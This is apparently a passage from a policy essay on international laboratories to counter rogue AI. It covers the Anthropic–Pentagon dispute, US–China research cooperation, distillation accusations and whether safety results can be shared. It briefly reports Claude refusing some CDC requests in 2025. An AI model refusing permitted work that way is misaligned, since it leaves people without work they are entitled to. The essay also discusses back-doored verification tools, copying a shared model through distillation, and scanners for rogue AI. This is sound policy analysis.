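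On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

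The Pentagon has a serious argument that elected governments, which answer for their wars, can't let each supplier decide which lawful operations to support. Soldiers who rely on a model also need to know that it won't refuse an instruction halfway through a mission. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the CDC, the US public health agency, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped to resolve the problem.

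At a hearing in May, Gregory Katsas, one of the majority judges, worried more generally that AI is unpredictable and "might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. A spokesman quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department didn't want weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, the dispute was about whether a company should have any veto.

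These are good reasons for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, but much weaker reasons for stopping its contractors from using Claude on unrelated civilian work. That wider ban should worry a countermeasure laboratory most, even one that never sells anything to an army, because large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft are defence contractors. If the government imposed a similar ban on a laboratory that rented their computers, the laboratory could lose most of its computing power within days.

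A headquarters agreement would protect the laboratory's building and staff, but it wouldn't oblige Amazon to keep the laboratory as a customer. Anthropic had a large business to pay for its lawyers, and Lin's ruling still came six months after Trump's order. A small non-profit might have given in or closed. The dispute supports Bengio's wish for laboratories in several countries, because the others could continue if one government put pressure on the laboratory in its territory. It also casts doubt on his assumption that democratic governments are safe hosts.

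### What rivals could study together

Bengio would admit only democracies to the research network. He expects authoritarian governments to put their own survival first and to use AI for surveillance and policing. But in his testimony he also proposed a worldwide treaty covering AI safety, governance and countermeasures. He seems to want China to follow common rules and use some of the results without joining the network.

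The practical case for giving China a larger role is strong. The players in the RAND exercises judged that they would need China's help against a rogue AI, and Chinese engineers could help faster if they had already practised with the people asking for it.

Bengio also co-wrote *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which begins with precedents for such cooperation. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries were safer if neither had an accident, and American scientists could explain the devices without revealing how to build a better bomb.

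Researchers in the United States and China already work together more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' main foreign partner, although most American papers have no foreign co-author. The two governments cooperate much less, though in November 2024 their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

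Bucknall and colleagues consider four dangers of joint research. It might make AI more capable in general, help a rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to commit sabotage. They then compare four areas of research.

| Area | Example | A danger of cooperating | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | A rival hides a back door in the checking tool and only pretends to comply | More suitable |
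| Protocols | Common rules for reporting AI incidents | Countries bend the standards to suit their own companies | More suitable |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A rival uses it to develop harmful systems | Less suitable |
| Evaluations | Testing a model's hacking ability | Methods that bring out a model's best performance help a rival to improve its own | Less suitable |

To reduce the risk of a back door, they suggest developing the checking tools in the open and paying people who find hidden faults. They also identify safer projects within the difficult areas. For instance, it would probably be safer for rivals to test software that monitors AI agents than to test the agents themselves.

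The study doesn't measure how often past cooperation led to leaks, or compare the dangers with the benefits. But its distinctions apply well to countermeasures. Shutdown procedures and incident reports are protocols, and the methods for locating a runaway system's hardware resemble verification. Cooperating on the defence of a power grid is much harder, because the researchers would need to know where the grid was weak, and neither the United States nor China would want to tell the other that.

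### The distillation accusations

Trust between the two countries has since worsened. In September 2026 the US government accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use in building competing products.

The accusations show that a member of a countermeasure network could copy a shared defensive AI without stealing anything, by asking it a great many questions and training its own model on the answers. The network could limit and record the questions, but strict limits might leave members without enough help in an emergency. This is a good reason to be careful about sharing the most capable systems with any member.

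The accusations also make it politically harder for an American president to accept Chinese researchers as partners. But if the accusations are true, excluding China from a laboratory wouldn't keep its companies far behind for long, since they have already learned a lot from models they weren't supposed to copy.

### China's own organisation

China has founded its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It proposed the organization in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, and two of the world's largest democracies, Brazil and Indonesia (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). Iran, Vietnam and several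 others followed on 31 July.

By November the organisation had 38 founding members. China had just become the first to ratify the agreement, and preparations for full operation were continuing, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*. The organisation's stated purpose is to help countries benefit from AI, and Beijing's priorities are cooperation and building AI skills in poorer countries. The founding agreement also mentions safety, but the organisation has not announced a programme of countermeasure research.

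António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the launch and said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table." Many governments that Bengio's network would leave out probably agree. China offers them training and a place among the founders, while a small group of democracies would offer them the results it considered safe to release.

But the new organisation has the same problem of capture, in this case by China, which proposed it and hosts it, although *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as independent. An American developer would be at least as reluctant to lend it a model as a Chinese developer would be to lend one to Five Eyes. If it adopted the same incident forms and emergency contacts as the democratic network, the two could still exchange warnings without either side joining the other's organisation.

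### Whether a group of democracies can be neutral

A laboratory can be neutral without members from every country, as long as it puts its mission ahead of its sponsors' wishes. A laboratory with only democracies as members could still warn a Chinese software company about a flaw as quickly as an American one, and publish bad news about an American model without asking the US government's permission.

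Beijing would have reasons to doubt this. Bengio describes the expected conflict as one between humanity and rogue AIs, yet his membership rule would exclude about a sixth of humanity in China alone. The laboratories would work in secret with the intelligence agencies of China's rivals. If one group of countries could block almost every cyberattack, its members might also be more tempted to attack others, because they would have less fear of retaliation. A Chinese general might therefore see a powerful defensive AI as a threat, much as Soviet generals saw American missile defence, however sincere the scientists were.

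The word "democracy" also needs a workable definition. Members might disagree about which countries qualify, and a member's elections could become less free after it joined. A rule for suspending such a member would have to work quickly without letting the others use it against any government they disliked. The founders could avoid some of these arguments by setting conditions on conduct instead, such as independent courts, secure laboratories and a record of reporting software flaws. Some democracies would fail, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic would raise doubts about whether the United States met the conditions.

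Bengio's network is better described as independent of companies and of any single government than as neutral between the United States and China. That independence is still a considerable advantage over a national laboratory, but the members couldn't expect Beijing to accept their findings simply because a non-profit produced them.

### Restricted research with shared results

Bengio's compromise is to keep the research among trusted members and share many of the safety results with everyone. This works well for procedures, because members need China to have the emergency contacts, the incident forms and the shutdown plan, and none of these would help China attack another country.

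Software repairs are harder to share safely. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, and AI makes this quicker. After the PHP repairs came out, attacks on a researcher's decoy servers succeeded within five days. Countries that learned of a repair only on the day of its release would be the most exposed. The network would have to tell every country about a repair at the same time and help the slower ones install it.

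Sharing safety methods has a different drawback, because some of them also make models more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and improves its performance as well as its safety. A rule that allowed only methods with no benefit to a rival's AI industry would block some of the most valuable ones. The network should probably release a method if it makes accidents much less likely and gives a rival only a small commercial gain.

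The compromise works worst for detection tools. Chinese officials would be unlikely to install a secret program from a foreign laboratory on their networks, and American officials wouldn't install a Chinese one. A partial solution, modelled on antivirus software, is for the network to publish the program that scans for rogue AI, so that any government could inspect it and compile its own copy. Each government would add its own confidential list of warning signs and could exchange some of them with others. A leak would expose one list, which its owner could replace, and the program would keep working everywhere.

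The dangerous and protective abilities of a frontier-level defensive AI can't be separated, because they come from the same weights. The members would have to keep those weights to themselves, and other countries would have only the members' word, and perhaps an inspector's, that nobody would use the weights for an attack.
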